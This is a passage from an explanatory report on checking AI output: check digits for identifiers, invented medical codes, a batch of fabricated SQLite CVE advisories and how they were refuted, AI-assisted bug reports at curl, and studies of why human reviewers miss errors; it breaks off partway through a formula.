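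Even that may be too high. Some of the addresses counted as invented came from the chatbot's search results, so they were probably real pages that the archive never saved. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate them.

Automatic checkers also struggle with websites that block them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, it could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. In a sample of 600 such addresses opened in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A program should therefore pass addresses it can't classify to a person instead of marking them as fake.

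A link checker only helps if the model uses its results. GPT-5-nano, a small model, kept proposing web addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

### What a check digit can catch

Many codes end in a check digit, which a computer calculates from the other digits. It detects typing errors without looking anything up. The ISBN, the number that identifies an edition of a book, is a good example. The International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017) has the ISBN 978-92-95055-12-4. To test it, multiply the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results:

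9×1 + 7×3 + 8×1 + 9×3 + 2×1 + 9×3 + 5×1 + 0×3 + 5×1 + 5×3 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 126

The check digit is whatever brings the total up to the next multiple of ten. Here that is 130 − 126 = 4, which matches the last digit.

Changing any single digit breaks the match. According to MathWorld, swapping two different neighbouring digits also breaks it, unless they differ by 5. For example, swapping the first 5 and the 0 in the manual's "95055" gives 978-92-90555-12-4, which also passes.

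An invented ISBN with a random last digit has a one in ten chance of passing the check-digit test. A model can also copy a real ISBN and attach it to the wrong book, and the number will still pass. Only a catalogue entry can show which book the number belongs to, and the checker should compare the edition as well as the title.

The same limit applies to ORCID iDs, the numbers that distinguish researchers with similar names. The last character is a checksum, but ORCID states that the number contains no information about the person. An iD with a correct checksum could therefore belong to anyone registered with ORCID or to no one.

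### Medical codes

Hospitals translate patients' notes into codes for records, statistics and billing. SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms, includes a check digit in each code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries.

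Without a lookup, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist in the current American edition. When each distinct code was counted once, the share was 19% to 55%, because most invented codes appeared only a few times. Check digits would have exposed nearly all of the invented codes, since at least 96% of the distinct ones broke the format rules, usually because the last digit was wrong.

When the models had to choose from five candidates retrieved from SNOMED CT, the two Claude models produced one invented code each and GPT-5.2 produced none. A lookup can therefore almost eliminate invented codes, but it cannot ensure that the model chooses the right one. In a test without the lookup, where the researchers marked the phrases to be coded, only 35% to 52% of the real codes the models gave matched the answer key.

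Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells competing software that helped produce the answer key. These figures therefore probably understate the models' accuracy. The count of non-existent codes is more reliable because it does not depend on the key.

Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the different codes that the models gave without a lookup were real but withdrawn. Withdrawn codes pass the check digit test and appear in old copies of the catalogue, so a checker has to use the current edition and confirm that the code is still active.

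Codes without a check digit offer less protection. In ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes, M25.561 means pain in the right knee and M25.562 means pain in the left. Confusing the last digit produces another valid code, which records the pain in the wrong knee. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) finds that most near misses occur in the last or second-to-last level of the code. Comparing the chosen code with its neighbours corrected some of these errors, including one about a knee.

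*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026), a study of surgical billing in Germany, shows that the official catalogue can help little by itself. The researchers gave 100 reports of operations on a type of brain tumour to GPT-5. They counted a report as correct only if the model covered every required part of the procedure. The last column includes real codes applied wrongly, which the researchers also call hallucinations.

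| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly (of 100) | Invented or misapplied codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Written rules for this operation | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

The 662-page catalogue halved the number of invented or misapplied codes, but the number of fully correct reports did not rise. The large improvement came from rules and examples that explained when each code applies. A human checker needs the same information, because a code's description may fit the operation even when a billing rule excludes that code. The rules covered only one kind of surgery at one hospital, so other departments would have to write and test their own.

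Human coders make mistakes too. In an earlier study by the same group, which used less strict marking, surgeons coded 69% of reports correctly. Trained coders can work well with AI suggestions. In a 13-week randomised trial at a hospital in Taiwan, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI assistance saved ten certified coders time without reducing their accuracy. The coders could compare each suggestion with the patient's record, and looking up a code in a catalogue can't replace that check.

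### Where to check each identifier

| Identifier | Authoritative record | Existence check | Match check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | The package registry and the project's official site | Look up the exact name | Compare it with the project's own install instructions, then check the publisher and creation date |
| Web address | The live site and the domain's registration record | Request the page, and search a web archive if that fails | Compare the site's owner and the page's title with those claimed |
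| ISBN | The publisher's or a national library's catalogue | Test the check digit, then search the catalogue | Compare the title, author and edition |
| ORCID iD | ORCID's register | Test the last character, then open the record | Compare the name and publications |
| Bank account number (IBAN) | The bank that holds the account | Test the check digits, then ask the bank | Compare the account holder's name |
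| SNOMED CT code | The current national edition | Test the check digit, then search the edition | Compare the description with the patient's notes and confirm that the code is active |
| Diagnosis or billing code | The official catalogue for the year of treatment | Search the catalogue | Compare the description and coding rules with the patient's record |
| DOI | The DOI registration record | Resolve the DOI | Compare the title, authors and year |
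| CVE number (for a known software flaw) | The public CVE catalogue | Search the catalogue | Compare the product and affected versions |

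## Checking security advisories

A security advisory describes a software flaw, the versions it affects and usually a way to fix it. Most advisories carry a CVE number, which refers to one entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. Companies worldwide use that catalogue to decide what to patch, so one false entry can waste the time of many people who never saw the original report.

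An invented CVE number is easy to detect because a search of the catalogue finds no entry for it. In a 2025 test, ChatGPT, then running an older model, wrote plausible advisories for 97% of the fake CVE numbers it received. By the summer of 2026, some genuine CVE numbers referred to flaws that did not exist, which is harder to detect.

### From a report to the patch queue

Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the software's makers, who confirm it and write a fix. The CVE number comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign numbers for a defined range of products. Many software makers are CNAs for their own products and get the first chance to assign a number. For a product that no CNA covers, the finder can fill in a public form at MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the catalogue and is a CNA of last resort.

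Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should have "reasonable evidence" that a flaw exists, but it does not have to reproduce it. The CNA should try to notify the software's maker, although a CNA of last resort may skip this if the maker is not a CNA. If the CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number anyway, so that people have a name for the issue while they discuss it.

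Other bodies then add a list of affected products and a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 or more counts as critical. The best known is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every entry. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024.

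NIST now gives priority to entries that could do the most widespread harm, such as flaws in critical software or flaws that attackers already exploit. It labels the others "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis, though anyone can request an analysis by email. It also no longer routinely scores entries that the CNA has already scored. The Hacker News (2026) reports that unanalysed entries from before March 2026 went into a "Not Scheduled" category unless attackers were known to exploit them. A flaw without a score may therefore still be harmful, and an existing score may come only from the CNA.

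Finally, scanning software at each company compares the installed programs with these databases and opens a ticket for every match, often starting with the highest scores.

| Step | Who acts | What they should check | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder | That the flaw is real and a test triggers it | Everything, if the finder is careless or dishonest |
| CVE number | The CNA | That there is reasonable evidence of a flaw | Whether the test works and the maker agrees |
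| Severity score | The CNA, NIST or the US cybersecurity agency, CISA | How serious the described flaw would be | Whether the description is true |
| Packaged software | A distributor, such as Red Hat | Whether its own version has the flaw | Little, if someone reads the code |
| Patch queue | The company's security team | Whether it runs an affected version | Whether the flaw exists |

### The SQLite advisories

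SQLite is a small database engine built into many phones and programs, including browsers. In late July 2026, a batch of new CVE entries described serious flaws in it and linked to advisories in a single, newly created GitHub repository. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) shows that MITRE reserved the number for one of these entries on 7 June and published the entry on 27 July.

Official databases soon rated several of the flaws critical. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6.

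People who read the source code reached a different conclusion. On 29 July, SQLite's lead developer Hipp (2026) wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample of the entries had not yet turned up a valid one. The Linux company SUSE had told him that it ran many of them through the AI model Claude, whose output described them as "fabricated".

The next day the security company JFrog published a detailed analysis, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026). Berger compared six of the advisories with SQLite's code and ran each one's proof of concept, the input that is supposed to trigger the flaw.

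| CVE number | NVD score | What the code showed | Proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | A cited function did not exist in that version | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The claimed fix did not exist | Invalid SQL, rejected |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines had nothing to do with the claim | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | A cited function did not exist in that version | Rejected as malformed |
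| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines did not exist | Rejected as malformed |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | A real function had the wrong number of arguments | Ran normally |

JFrog then audited 55 advisories from the same account and found that 54 were completely fabricated. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified its CVE details.

MITRE rejected the batch on 31 July, four days after the entries appeared. That day, in a message to a security mailing list titled *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Oracle's Coopersmith (2026) explained that the entries had got through because MITRE and most other CNAs that assign CVE numbers for other people's code "operate on the honor system". They do so because they often lack the money or equipment to reproduce a report.

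MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers, according to Hipp. The rules don't require a CNA of last resort to do so, though one email would probably have exposed the batch. The current rules date from August, after the incident, but their revision history lists no change on this point.

Some details remained online after the rejection. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* (2026) marks that entry as rejected but still says that SQLite's developers released a fix in version 3.41.1 on 2 May 2026. SQLite was at version 3.53.4 by July. Spain's cybersecurity institute lists a neighbouring entry, which may not belong to the batch, as both withdrawn and critical, with a score of 9.8 (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51261* (2026)). A scanner that reads only the score would still flag that entry for patching.

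### Checking CVE-2026-51296

According to this advisory, SQLite 3.41 frees memory at line 3555 of json.c and then uses it again at line 3575. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of flaw, called a use-after-free, to crash a program or steal data from it.

SQLite's developers keep a public list of CVE entries about their software, and Berger did not find this one there. He then opened json.c in version 3.41.0. The file has 2,706 lines, so the cited lines do not exist. The function named in the advisory does exist, about 2,000 lines earlier, and Berger found no memory error in it.

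A careless reporter could still have found a real flaw but named the wrong version. Petr Khartskhaev, who maintains SQLite for the Linux distribution Fedora, had already considered this possibility on 28 July in *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, a ticket opened by Nair (2026). He found the code the advisory seemed to describe at lines 3555 to 3575 of the newest version. It had barely changed since version 3.45.0, which came out after the version named in the advisory. The function releases the memory only just before it finishes, and never uses it again. A second entry, CVE-2026-51298, described the same lines.

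Khartskhaev found no sign that SQLite's developers had acknowledged the flaw, and he could not reproduce it. Berger could not reproduce it either, because SQLite rejected the input before it reached the code in question. Khartskhaev closed the ticket less than five hours after it opened. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* later confirmed that the company's products were not affected.

The missing line 3555 is a strong warning that a program could have caught, but it shows only that the advisory is wrong about the version. A person ruled out the flaw itself by finding and reading the right code.

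### The full procedure

A company that does not use the product at all can stop at once. Otherwise the checks run as follows:

1. **Read the maker's security page and the current CVE entry.** The entry may now be marked as rejected or disputed. If the maker's page does not mention the flaw, that is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because the developers may still be investigating or preparing a fix.
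2. **Open the cited code in the cited version.** Download the source from the official repository, switch to the exact version and look for the file, function and line. If any of them is missing, search the newest version and the project's history. The function cited in CVE-2026-51302, for example, was real, but SQLite's developers added it only in 2025.
3. **Find the fix.** Compare the last affected version with the first fixed one. CVE-2026-51303 was supposedly fixed in SQLite 3.51.3 by a change to the file expr.c, but that file is identical in 3.51.2. A real flaw may not have a fix yet, so this check can only refute an advisory that claims there is one.
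4. **Reproduce the flaw in isolation.** Read the proof of concept first, since some are malicious. Then build the official release on a machine or in a container without passwords or access to other systems, and run the test there. Berger used AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors even when the program does not crash.
5. **Work out the exposure.** Find out which systems run an affected version, whether the vulnerable feature is switched on, whether an outsider can reach it and whether attackers are already exploiting it.

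Software can do part of the second step. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions cited in a report exist. Looking up the cited names and line numbers in the stated version would have flagged at least three of the six SQLite advisories in the table. It would have passed CVE-2026-51300, which cites two real lines, a comment and a request for memory. Someone has to read those lines to see that they are unrelated to the supposed flaw.

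Berger warns against leaving the whole job to an AI agent. An agent told to fix a fabricated flaw may search for a nonexistent function and then change working code.

### What happened at curl

JFrog also ran the SQLite advisories through an AI-text detector, which flagged them as AI-generated. However, curl's experience shows that rejecting every AI-written report would mean losing some valid ones.

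curl is a free program for transferring data, with around thirty billion installed copies. Its maintainers used to pay a bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities. AI-written junk poured in during 2025, and they ended the payments in January 2026, when fewer than 5% of reports were valid. Not all the AI reports were junk even then. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news site as saying that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

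By April the problem had changed. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before the AI era. Almost every report used AI, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

The security reports sent to curl probably improved mainly because the tools got better. Asked what curl had done to improve them, Stenberg (posting as bagder, 2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had, however, just stopped paying for reports, which gave people less reason to send junk in the hope of money. But maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all dropped a bounty at the same time.

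Good reports still take time to check. Stenberg said in a May post, quoted by Willison (2026), that curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had started to worry about his working hours. In July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them.

The most detailed figures come from November, when Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five of them, or 11%, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

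The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for things that needed fixing. The 11% is not strictly comparable with the figure from April because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

An Anthropic researcher had already used the same service in September to find CVE-2026-92392, one of the worst flaws in curl in years. It was a use-after-free that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. curl's maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks.

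### Why AI authorship is a poor filter

Knowing that a report is AI-written helps to separate true reports from false ones only if AI writing is more common in one group than in the other. Stenberg wrote that by autumn, every one of the hundreds of recent reports to curl had involved AI to some extent. A rule against AI-written reports would have rejected all of them, including, at April's rate, 15 or 16 real vulnerabilities in every hundred reports.

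How well a report is written is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. People at the July forum said that obvious junk was disappearing and that reports now often looked professional even when they were wrong.

A sensible intake rule is to require evidence. In the guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg asks reporters for a short opening paragraph in their own words, the exact version, a script that triggers the problem and, if possible, a fix. The opening paragraph tests the reporter's understanding, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences has not understood it. The script used to be the hardest part of a report, but AI tools now make it easy to write, so requiring one adds little work for honest reporters and saves maintainers a lot.

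Even so, discarding every report without a working script would miss some real flaws. It is safer to review those reports last, unless the flaw would be severe if real.

### Dismissing a real flaw

After the SQLite incident, Hipp advised people who saw new CVE entries for SQLite that they could "probably assume they are fake". This was reasonable that week, when dozens of fabrications had just appeared, but it would be dangerous as a lasting rule. As a user pointed out in the same discussion, some CVE entries for SQLite have been valid. MITRE's mass rejection may have included the one advisory with a real bug, in which case that bug lost its CVE number along with the fakes.

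Investigating a fake advisory takes a few hours, whereas dismissing a real one can leave open a flaw that lets an attacker into the whole system. Under the rule for deciding how much to check, a report of a severe flaw in an exposed system is therefore worth investigating even when it is probably fake.

People are most tempted to dismiss a real flaw when a test of it fails. On 3 December 2025, the makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw, later known as React2Shell, that let attackers run their own code on servers. VulnCheck, a company that reviews published attack code, found that the first proofs of concept were almost all useless and AI-generated. A working one appeared on 4 December. Baines (2025) reports in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that VulnCheck had approved 128 proofs of concept and blocked 127 by noon on 10 December.

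Anyone who ran one of the early scripts against their own server would probably have seen nothing happen, whether or not the server was vulnerable. Let v be the chance, before the test, that the server is vulnerable, and s the chance that the script works on a vulnerable server. If the script never succeeds on a safe server, the chance that the server is vulnerable after a failed test is:

v·(1 − s) / (v·(1 − s) + 1 − v)

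Suppose v is 50%. If the script has only a 5% chance of working, a failed test lowers the chance that the server is vulnerable from 50% to 49%. For a script picked at random from the 255 that VulnCheck had reviewed, s is about 50% (if every approved script works), and a failed test lowers the chance to 33%. A failed test is reassuring only if the script is reliable. If s is 95%, the chance that the server is vulnerable falls to about 5%.

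Running a script first on a copy of the software known to have the flaw shows whether the script is reliable. If it succeeds there but fails on the company's own server with the same setup, the failure is evidence that the server doesn't have the flaw. One of the React2Shell repositories included a ready-made vulnerable copy for this purpose.

No such control was possible for the SQLite advisories, because no version had the flaws. Berger's failed tests were therefore weaker evidence than the missing functions and the harmless code.

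### The cost of patching in a hurry

Some security teams patch everything at once instead of checking each advisory. This keeps them from dismissing a real flaw, but patches can break things. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government bodies. One of them grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

The evidence that security patches caused an outage is strongest for the National Security Agency, which lost an internal network on 17 November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the loss to urgent patches for the programming language PHP. After the patching, some systems did "not come back up". But the agency described the work as routine maintenance.

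The other cases are less clear. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, but did not disclose what the fix was for. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages.

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a security executive as saying that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. The number of patches has grown. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

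Attackers will never use most of these flaws. The same article gives VulnCheck's count of 100,000 CVE entries for 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share is higher, but a company usually has time to test a patch before installing it everywhere.

To weigh the delay, suppose that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that loses 500 hours of work, and that a day of testing cuts this chance to 0.2%. Testing then saves 9 hours on average (1.8% of 500). If a successful attack would lose 10,000 hours, waiting a day is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack on that day is below 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. The chance is probably below that for an obscure flaw on an internal machine, but not for a flaw like React2Shell on a public web server, which the company should patch immediately or take offline.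 If the flaw is fabricated, the chance of an attack is zero, so any outage that the change causes is a pure loss.

### New rules for AI companies

The CVE Program has responded to the flood with a pilot for leading AI companies that want to become CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) and assign CVE numbers to the flaws their models find. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires them to supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, look for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix. They may not assign numbers for products whose makers are CNAs. For other products, they must contact the maker and can publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The pilot runs for six months before a formal review.

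Requiring reproducible evidence clearly improves on the general rules. The SQLite advisories would have failed that requirement, since none of the six proofs of concept that Berger tested worked. But the pilot covers only the companies that join it, and the person behind those advisories could still use MITRE's public form. The requirements also don't specify what "human validation" involves, so a person who skims a report and approves it might satisfy them.

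The 72-hour limit may be too short for the people who receive the findings. Even curl's experienced maintainers needed several days for the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner. At the forum on 30 July, a CISA official warned that overloaded software makers might struggle to validate findings in time.

More than 700 people registered for that forum, and CVE Program (2026) summarises their survey answers. Most reported a large rise in findings and a lower share of useful ones. Deciding which findings were real had become the main bottleneck, ahead of discovering them, and many mentioned backlogs and burnout. AI tools helped with drafting and analysis but did not make up for the extra volume, and open-source maintainers reported little reduction in manual work.

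The survey results are gloomier than Stenberg's account of report quality at curl. The survey was a trial run among people who chose to attend, and it combined organisations with very different ways of receiving reports. The summary suggests that teams with stronger filters see better reports than those that accept anything. In both accounts, there is too much to check.

Some speakers thought the alarm was overdone. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws, and that a longer list does not mean more danger. He describes the catalogue fairly, but many companies treat it as a list of flaws to fix.

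Software makers can gain more control by becoming CNAs, as curl did. Its maintainers now decide which curl flaws get a number, and a finder who disagrees can appeal to MITRE. The first appeal reached curl in February 2026 and concerned a bug that only a very unusual web address could trigger. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing in June that the bug did not need a number. When a user suggested that SQLite become a CNA too, Hipp looked at the instructions and declined, saying he already had "enough process" in his life.

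## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

Florida's court rule and the CVE pilot for AI companies both rely on a person noticing errors. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that people do not always review AI content effectively or consistently. Most experiments on why reviewers fail come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known correct one. The results are therefore better evidence of how reviewers make mistakes than of how often lawyers or programmers would make them.

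### Six explanations

At least six things can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output, and the approved document looks the same in each case. An organisation can find out which ones are responsible by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether reviewers then catch more errors.

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a source that is usually right | Accepts the output because earlier ones were correct | Attributing the same text to a less reliable source |
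| Anchoring on the first answer seen | Starts from the AI's answer and adjusts it too little | Asking for the reviewer's own answer first |
| Judging by fluency and format | Treats good prose or a complete reference as a sign of accuracy | Putting the same error in clumsy prose |
| Fading attention when errors are rare | Skims, or wants more evidence before flagging anything | Putting the same error in a batch with many others |
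| Lack of time | Checks some items and skips the rest | Allowing more minutes per item |
| Lack of knowledge or access | Looks carefully but cannot recognise the error | Supplying the source, or a reviewer who knows the field |

Some of the earlier cases fit one explanation better than the others. The lawyer in *Farris* worked on his AI-drafted brief for six hours, so he had time to open at least some of the sources. The official who sent Deloitte twelve corrections about links and page numbers was checking the format. People who represent themselves in court often can't afford a case law database, and being careful doesn't make up for that. The causes also combine, because a reviewer who is short of time has more reason to judge by appearance.

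### Trained physicians and flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had learned about the risks. Their 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references.

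Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against them, and for sensible next steps.

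| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three flawed ones, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

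Twenty hours of training did not prevent this drop. The training may have reduced it, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The study also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference is hard to interpret. The physicians in the error-free group had correct advice on every case. A physician in the other group who rejected all three errors, but could not solve those cases alone, would still have scored lower. The difference therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of useful advice, and automation bias accounts only for the harm.

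### Persuasive explanations

A larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared doctors with people who have no medical training. Orson Xu of Columbia University and his colleagues asked nearly 800 people to judge skin conditions using an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

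If both figures are percentage-point changes from the same baseline, the explanations help laypeople overall only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 divided by 34). A more accurate AI would easily exceed that threshold, but its remaining errors would be just as persuasive.

Experienced primary care physicians were no less accurate when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong answer, but medical students deferred to it more. Xu's explanation is that experts test the argument against what they already know, while beginners may treat the argument itself as evidence. If this is right, fluent output most harms reviewers who lack the knowledge to check the content.

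Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. Anchoring could explain this, but physicians may also have simply accepted the AI's answer instead of working out their own.

Reviewers may defer to people as well as to machines. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, published on Springer Nature Communities, describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians accurate or inaccurate advice on X-rays and labeled it as coming from either an AI or a person. The researchers report that inaccurate advice misled physicians under both labels. Telling reviewers that a machine wrote something may therefore do little to make them check it more carefully.

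### Errors that are rare

People who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. When they cut the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

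People also miss rare targets more often in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening and 12% in the session, where half the cases had cancer. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, but radiologists may have taken more care in a special session, which would account for part of it.

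How often people spot a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. Players of a game about spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). If the same holds for text, a reviewer who corrects wrong page numbers every day could still miss an error that appears once a year, such as an invented quotation.

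### A stricter standard or a wandering mind

A reviewer could miss rare errors because they have become harder to see, or because the reviewer now wants more evidence before flagging one. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong items from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an item. In this invented example, only the criterion changes:

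| | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are common | 89% | 11% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Errors are rare | 69% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.75 |

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

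A stricter criterion for flagging errors is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm do equal damage, because most doubtful items in a nearly clean batch are correct. It is a mistake when misses do far more damage. In the earlier court filing example, missing an invented case wasted 3,000 minutes and a false alarm wasted 20, so the lawyer should flag doubtful citations even if most turn out to be sound.

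Boredom may also be a major reason reviewers miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing the prevalence did little to help them predict who would miss the target.

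Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because the competing statistical models fitted the data almost equally well. Participants also reported on their own attention, and answering those questions may have brought their minds back to the task.

The two explanations, a stricter criterion and mind wandering, predict different false alarm rates. Reviewers who become stricter about what counts as an error miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. In the T experiment, mind wandering increased both misses and false alarms. A test that mixes seeded errors with correct items can therefore suggest which problem a team has.

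### From images to text

These experiments used pictures that people judge in seconds, so applying their results to documents takes some guesswork. Scanning a list of 200 references for one that looks odd is a fairly similar task. Looking up each reference in a database is different because the result is usually clear, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for weeks may stop doing the lookups.

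Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each item whether they had been right. People who review AI output rarely find out, so their shift should be smaller. The rarity of errors should have the opposite effect, because rarer targets produce larger shifts. Targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time in most of the experiments, while invented references in PubMed Central are far rarer, at an estimated 0.27%.

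When errors are rare, reviewers may even flag too much on some kinds of judgement. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied by degree, without getting feedback on their choices. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Checking whether a source supports a claim can be a similar judgement, because support can be partial. A reviewer who stops encountering blatant mismatches might begin to object to harmless differences in wording. That would be under-reliance on the AI, and nobody appears to have tested for this effect with AI-written citations.

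### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists an AI more accurate than they were did not improve their work, as it would have if they had simply deferred to it. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition. The researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

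The 2019 AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average includes both gains and losses. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also improved average performance when radiologists had been unsure, but worsened it when radiologists had been highly confident that a condition was absent.

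Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

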